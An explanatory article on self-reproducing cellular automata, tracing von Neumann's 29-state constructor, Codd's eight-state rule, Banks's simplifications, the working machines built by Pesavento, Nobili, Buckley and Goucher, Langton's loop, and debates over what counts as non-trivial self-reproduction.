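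With one head and an unmarked tape, the automaton is an ordinary universal Turing machine, so it is locally universal. But heads never multiply, and a cell changes only when a head is in it or enters it, so a finite number of heads can sustain only a limited number of changing patterns at once. If the background contains infinitely many heads, each remains between the starting positions of its two neighbours. A disturbance in one area then cannot spread indefinitely, so the number of new copies is again limited.

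A single head can simulate the whole 29-state grid on its tape, including von Neumann's self-reproducing machine. But the head would have to update the simulated cells one after another, so every copy would run more slowly as the population grew, and no pattern of fixed duration would appear in ever greater numbers. Cotler and colleagues give the same reason for not relying on certain simulations by reversible automata. Their theorem is about machines that consist of the automaton's own cells and run at its own pace, so somebody who counts simulated offspring as real will not see it as a limit on self-reproduction.

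Global universality is enough for universal self-reproduction, because a globally universal automaton can simulate one that contains a universal self-reproducer while preserving its layout in space. It is not necessary, since some reversible automata contain universal self-reproducers but cannot simulate irreversible automata of the same dimension. Rule 110, a one-dimensional automaton with two states, is known to be locally universal. Cotler and colleagues conjecture that it also supports universal self-reproduction, but the question is still open.

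### Self-reproduction and the halting problem

Every general programming language has quines, programs that print their own text. A quine uses part of its text twice, much as von Neumann's machine uses its description, but it only prints text and then stops, while von Neumann's machine builds another working machine that begins to reproduce. Sayama argues that the machine's proper counterpart in computation is a process found in Turing's work on the halting problem.

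The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will stop. Turing proved that no general procedure can do this. Sayama considers a machine M′ that receives the description of a program and tries to determine whether the program stops when given its own description as input. If M′ receives its own description, it has to work out what M′ does with the description of M′, which requires working out the same thing again, without end. Replacing "work out the behaviour" with "build the structure" gives von Neumann's scheme, in which a machine with its own description builds a machine with its own description. The controller attaches a description to the machine it has built, which corresponds to giving a program its own description as input.

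Sayama therefore suggests that a reproducing organism can be seen as a never-ending attempt to solve the halting problem for itself. The two processes are formally similar, but von Neumann's constructor finishes its offspring after a finite time and comes to rest, and only the line of descendants is endless. In the computation, M′ never reaches an answer because each level needs the result of the one below it. This regress also arises only if M′ follows the program's behaviour step by step. Turing's theorem rules out every other method as well, so the regress alone does not explain why the halting problem is undecidable.

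## Can it be done with simpler cells or smaller machines?

The construction theorem does not limit how complicated a single cell may be. If every cell contained a whole computer, self-reproduction would be easy, because each cell could run a program for copying itself into its neighbours. The result is interesting only if the cells are simple and self-reproduction comes from how the machine is organised. *Simple Self-Reproducing Universal Automata* (Arbib, 1966) goes some way towards more complicated cells. Each cell can carry out an internal program of up to 20 instructions, which makes the self-reproducing machine easier to program.

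The cp4space blog post *Fully self-directed replication* (2018) measures a rule by the number of bits needed to write out its table, which is the number of distinct neighbourhoods times the bits needed for one state. Von Neumann's rule takes about 100 million bits, and the first serious attempt to simplify it takes 25,056.

### Codd's eight states

Edgar Codd, who later invented the relational database, reduced the 29 states to eight in his 1965 doctoral thesis at Michigan, *Propagation, Computation, and Construction in Two-Dimensional Cellular Spaces*, which he published as a book in 1968. *Codd's Self-Replicating Computer* (Hutton, 2010) repeats a story that the work began in a pub, where Codd bet a fellow student a beer that he could do what von Neumann had done with far fewer states.

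Codd's signals travel along a path of "core" cells in state 1, between two rows of "sheath" cells in state 2. State 0 is blank, and states 4, 5, 6 and 7 are four kinds of signal. Each signal has a 0 behind it, which gives it a direction. Here a 7 is moving right towards the closed end of a path, with c for core and s for sheath:

```
  s s s s s s s s
  c c c 0 7 c c s
  s s s s s s s s
```

In the modified version of the rule printed in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata* (Langton, 1984), the remaining state, state 3, is a short-lived intermediate that appears where a signal hits the sheath.

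What happens at the end of a path depends on the order in which signals reach it:

| Action | Signals |
|---|---|
| lengthen the path by one cell | 7, 6 |
| extend it to the left | 4, 4, 5, 6 |
| extend it to the right | 5, 5, 4, 6 |
| withdraw it by one cell | 4, 5, 6, 6 |
| write a 1 | 7, 6, 4, 5, 7, 6 |
| erase a 1 | 6, 7, 4, 5, 6, 6 |
| read a cell | 7, 7 |

To lengthen the path, for example, the 7 turns the sheath cell at the closed end into a core cell. The 6 then builds new sheath around the exposed core and closes the end again.

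The arm builds a new machine in three stages. It first draws the machine's paths as bare core cells. It then injects the sequence 7, 5, 6, which covers the paths with sheath, so the arm does not have to place the sheath cell by cell. Finally, it injects 6, 7, 7, 6, 6, which starts the machine.

The machine reads its tape, a row of cells in states 0 and 1, by sending out two 7s and receiving an echo that depends on the state of the cell being read. Codd found this echo by accident while simulating the rule on a computer.

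The eight-state system is in some respects stronger than the 29-state one. Von Neumann's transmission cells work in only one direction, so his tape unit needs a separate return line and his arm needs two lines. Codd's path has no built-in direction, so a single path can carry a signal out and an echo back. It can also write, erase, turn and withdraw. Codd's rule treats all four directions alike, so a machine rotated by 90 degrees still works. Von Neumann's constructor would fail if rotated, because the code 10000 builds a right-pointing cell whichever way the constructor faces. But Codd's rule distinguishes left from right, so a mirror image of his machine would also fail.

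### Banks's results

Banks (1971), in *Information Processing and Transmission in Cellular Automata*, an MIT thesis, went further and also required the rule to be the same under reflection. People sometimes summarise the thesis as a reduction to two states, but it contains several results, and only one of them covers construction. The neighbourhood sizes below include the cell itself:

| States | Neighbourhood | Background | Result |
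|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 cells | infinite pattern | computation only |
| 3 | 5 cells | blank | computation only |
| 2 | 9 cells | blank | computation only |
| 4 | 5 cells | blank | computation and construction |

The two-state rule with a five-cell neighbourhood changes a cell in only two cases. A one becomes a zero if exactly two of its neighbours are ones and they lie on adjacent sides, so that the cell forms a corner. A zero becomes a one if three or four of its neighbours are ones. A wire is a strip of ones three cells thick, and a signal is a notch that moves along one edge.

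The background matters under this rule because a finite pattern of ones can never grow beyond a rectangle drawn around it. A zero outside the rectangle has at most one neighbour inside, so it can never become a one. A computation may need unlimited memory, so the whole memory has to be in place from the start. To let two-state patterns grow, the rule would have to turn a zero into a one when only one of its neighbours is a one. Banks pointed out that growth would then spread from some edges of the machine and never stop.

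A third state solves this problem. When a signal reaches the end of a special wire, it lengthens the wire by two cells and sends back an echo. Banks represents a number by the difference in length between two such wires. Lengthening one wire adds to the number, lengthening the other subtracts from it, and the number is zero when the two echoes return together. Marvin Minsky showed that two such numbers are enough for a universal computer. The two-state, nine-cell rule, in which a cell also responds to its diagonal neighbours, uses the same scheme.

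The four-state machine also has to build, and it must grow a new arm for each cell it places. Two signals set out from opposite ends of a row of cells and collide at a place that depends on their timing. The collision produces a bud, and further collisions lengthen it into an arm. Each later lengthening sends an echo back down the arm. If an echo reaches the row just as another pair of signals collides there, they produce a signal that runs out along the arm, destroys it and leaves a single cell just beyond where the arm ended.

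Banks's standard for construction is looser than Burks's. The constructor must be able to build a copy of itself and a machine for any specified computation, but it need not be able to build every pattern of passive cells. Banks designed and simulated the components but did not assemble them into a complete machine, which would have taken "a large amount of resources to show something already known".

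The number of states is therefore a poor measure of simplicity on its own. Codd had shown that two states are enough for construction if each cell can respond to 85 others. In 2018 cp4space presented a self-reproducing universal constructor in the Game of Life, John Conway's two-state rule, which uses the same nine-cell neighbourhood as Banks's. The constructor surrounds itself with up to four copies and then destroys itself. It is so large that each pixel of the published video represents 1,024 by 1,024 cells.

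### What simpler cells cost

Banks argued that simpler cells had not made anything else more complicated, since the two-state rule has three transitions and Codd's has hundreds. That holds for the rules and the basic components, but not for complete machines. A rough estimate for a self-reproducing machine under the four-state rule is 100 billion cells, and nobody has built one.

Codd's own machine went unbuilt for four decades. Langton thought in 1984 that it would occupy "many tens of thousands of cells". When Tim Hutton built it, after correcting minor errors in the design and the rule, it had 284 million cells. According to the abstract of the journal article, Hutton (2010), the body is 22,254 cells wide and 55,601 high, and the tape is 208 million cells long. Hutton ran the machine at 50 million steps per second on a desktop computer and estimated that at that speed it would need 1,000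 years, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ steps, to reproduce.

In a 1973 master's thesis, John Devore altered Codd's rule slightly, kept the eight states and designed a machine of 94,794 cells, about 3,000 times smaller than Hutton's. The eight states are therefore not the main reason for the size of Hutton's machine. A 1992 simulation, which cp4space credits to Hightower, showed the last steps of Devore's machine building an offspring, and full runs followed in the 2000s. Codd, like von Neumann, wanted to prove that such a machine could exist, so neither had much reason to make it small.

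Comparing the machines that people have built under von Neumann's rule and a closely related one is a fairer test of how much extra cell states help.

### The machines that ran

Umberto Pesavento, then an Italian high-school student, and Renato Nobili of the University of Padua completed the first working version in 1994. Pesavento's *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* describes a rule with 32 states. The three new states let a confluent cell pass one signal horizontally, one vertically, or both at once, so two lines can cross and von Neumann's coded channel becomes unnecessary. Under the new rule, a confluent cell can also store a bit by staying active until it has somewhere to send its pulse.

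The machine copies its tape before it builds its offspring. It first reads the tape from end to end and moves the constructing arm forward one cell for each digit, so the arm measures out the tape's length without counting. The machine then reads the tape backwards while the arm withdraws, writing a copy of each digit as it goes. It changes from one phase to the next when it reads the marker 11011 on the tape, which is symmetrical so that the machine can recognise it in both directions.

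The constructor's body has 6,329 cells and its tape has 145,315. Full reproduction takes about 63 billion steps, or two years at 1,000 steps per second, and Freitas and Merkle report that Pesavento's computers were not powerful enough for it. The construction he timed in the article took 449,127 steps, so it cannot have been a full reproduction. He had shown that the constructor worked, but nobody had yet seen it reproduce.

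Faster computers and better software both helped change this. In 2008 the free simulator Golly added support for these rules with hashlife, an algorithm that stores how a region of the grid develops and reuses the result wherever the same region appears again. These machines consist largely of repetitive wiring, so a run that would have taken years now takes minutes.

Pesavento's three extra states raised the question of whether von Neumann's original rule was enough in practice. William R. Buckley answered it in 2008 with complete self-reproducing machines that have 29 states and no crossing organs. Buckley also built 32-state machines that year, and in 2012 he and Adam Goucher, who writes cp4space, built a much faster one:

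| Machine | States | Body (cells) | Tape (cells) | Steps to reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesavento and Nobili, 1994 | 32 | 6,329 | 145,315 | 6.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Buckley, 2008 | 29 | 18,589 | 294,844 | 2.6 × 10¹¹ |
| Buckley, 2008 | 32 | 3,343 | 44,155 | 5.9 × 10⁹ |
| Goucher and Buckley, 2012 | 32 | 3,957 | 8,920 | 1.8 × 10⁸ |

Buckley designed both of the 2008 machines and gave them similar tape codes, so comparing them gives the best available estimate of how much the three extra states help. The machine without them has a body between five and six times as large and takes 44 times as long to reproduce.

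The running time depends mostly on the tape's length. In all four machines, the number of steps is between two and three times the square of that length. This is about as expected, since a signal has to travel to each tape cell and back, and the machine goes over the tape more than once. Shortening the tape saves far more time than shrinking the body. Goucher and Buckley used one or two digits for the most common building instructions and ten for the rarest, and they used three kinds of tape cell instead of two. Their machine's body is larger than that of Buckley's 32-state machine of 2008 because it has to decode this scheme, but cp4space's *Self-replication* explains that the shorter tape more than makes up for this.

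### Langton's loop

All these machines are large because they are universal. Christopher Langton, also at Michigan, asked how much of the machinery would still be needed if a machine only had to reproduce itself.

One of Codd's components is a looped path in which signals circulate indefinitely, sending a copy out along a side path each time around. Codd used it as a clock. Langton saw that it could also serve as a memory, and that if the circulating signals were themselves instructions for building, the machine would need no tape, reading arm or decoder.

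The difficulty was space. Codd's instruction for lengthening a path by one cell itself takes up six cells, so a loop seemed too small to hold its own description. Langton made the loop square, so that it needed to store instructions for only one side and one corner and could carry them out four times. That was still too long, so he changed the rule to make a single 7 lengthen the path and a pair of 4s turn it left. The whole description is then six 7s and two 4s (c is again core and s sheath):

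```
   s s s s s s s s
 s c 7 0 c 4 0 c 4 s
 s 0 s s s s s s 0 s
 s 7 s         s c s
 s c s         s c s
 s 0 s         s c s
 s 7 s         s c s
 s c s s s s s s c s s s s s
 s 0 7 c 0 7 c 0 7 c c c c c s
   s s s s s s s s s s s s s
```

The loop has 86 non-blank cells. Signals go round it anticlockwise, and copies of them leave along the arm at the lower right corner. After four circuits the arm has bent round and met itself. The signals that collide there produce two new ones, which cut the connection between parent and offspring and cause each to start a new arm. By then the offspring has its own set of circulating instructions. The process takes 151 steps, compared with billions for the universal machines.

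When another loop is in its way, a loop withdraws its arm and blocks its own path, which erases its instructions. The colony therefore grows like a coral reef, with a living edge around a dead interior.

Langton used the loop to argue against universality as a test of genuine self-reproduction. No natural organism has been shown to be a universal constructor, and the first self-replicating molecules almost certainly were not, so the test would exclude every known case of self-reproduction. Langton was objecting to universal construction, whereas Burks had required universal computation, but the objection applies equally to both. Langton proposed instead that a self-reproducer must direct its own copying and, like von Neumann's machine, must both follow its stored information and copy it. The loop follows its signals as instructions when they reach the end of the arm, and copies them at the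 junction.

The objection shows that self-reproduction does not require universality. Langton's replacement criterion is harder to apply, because the rule and the pattern always both contribute to reproduction. He allowed for this by asking only that responsibility lie "primarily" with the pattern, but he had also rewritten the rule to suit this particular loop.

Later designs make the problem clearer. John Byl's loop of 1989 has 12 cells and six states, and Chou and Reggia's loop of 1993 has six cells and eight states. The extreme case is Edward Fredkin's two-state rule, in which each cell takes the sum of its neighbours modulo 2. Every pattern reproduces under this rule, even a single cell, without directing its own reproduction. *Zero-Cell/Zero-Residue* (2025) describes a universal constructor with a blueprint of 12 cells and no permanent body. The cell rule presumably does much of the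 work of interpreting the blueprint, because there is no standing machinery to do it, so the constructor's cell count is not comparable with those of von Neumann's successors.

### McMullin's reply

Burks's test of universality excludes some nontrivial reproduction, and it also admits some that is trivial. McMullin, in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, cites a counterexample that Gabor Herman published in 1973. Herman's cells are simpler than von Neumann's and spread like a crystal, and each contains the head of a universal Turing machine. Each cell is therefore a self-reproducing universal computer, yet its reproduction is trivial.

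McMullin does not accept Langton's test either. He thinks the loop passes it but is still "clearly (?) trivial" (the question mark is his). In his view, both tests address a problem that was mainly Burks's. Von Neumann wanted to know how machines can build machines more complicated than themselves, and keep doing so without limit.

On this reading, a solution would be a class of machines that covers a wide range of complexity, in which every member can reproduce and heritable changes lead from one member to another. A single self-reproducing pattern of any size would not be enough. Von Neumann's design supplies such a class, because each extra device D that the tape can describe gives a different self-reproducing machine, and changing that description leads from one machine to another.

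This gives universal construction a purpose that Langton's objection does not address. A constructor that can build anything in a large class can also build whatever a changed description specifies. Langton's loop allows very little such variation. Extra 7s produce a larger loop that also reproduces, but no sequence of signals adds a new kind of component, and Byl's loop cannot vary even in size. Hiroki Sayama and others have since designed loops that mutate and compete for space, though their evolution has not proved open-ended. Reggia, Lohn and Chou (1998), in *Self-replicating Structures*, programmed small replicators to solve problems as they multiply. In their design, the useful work has to fit inside the loop, whereas von Neumann's D can be as large as its description allows.
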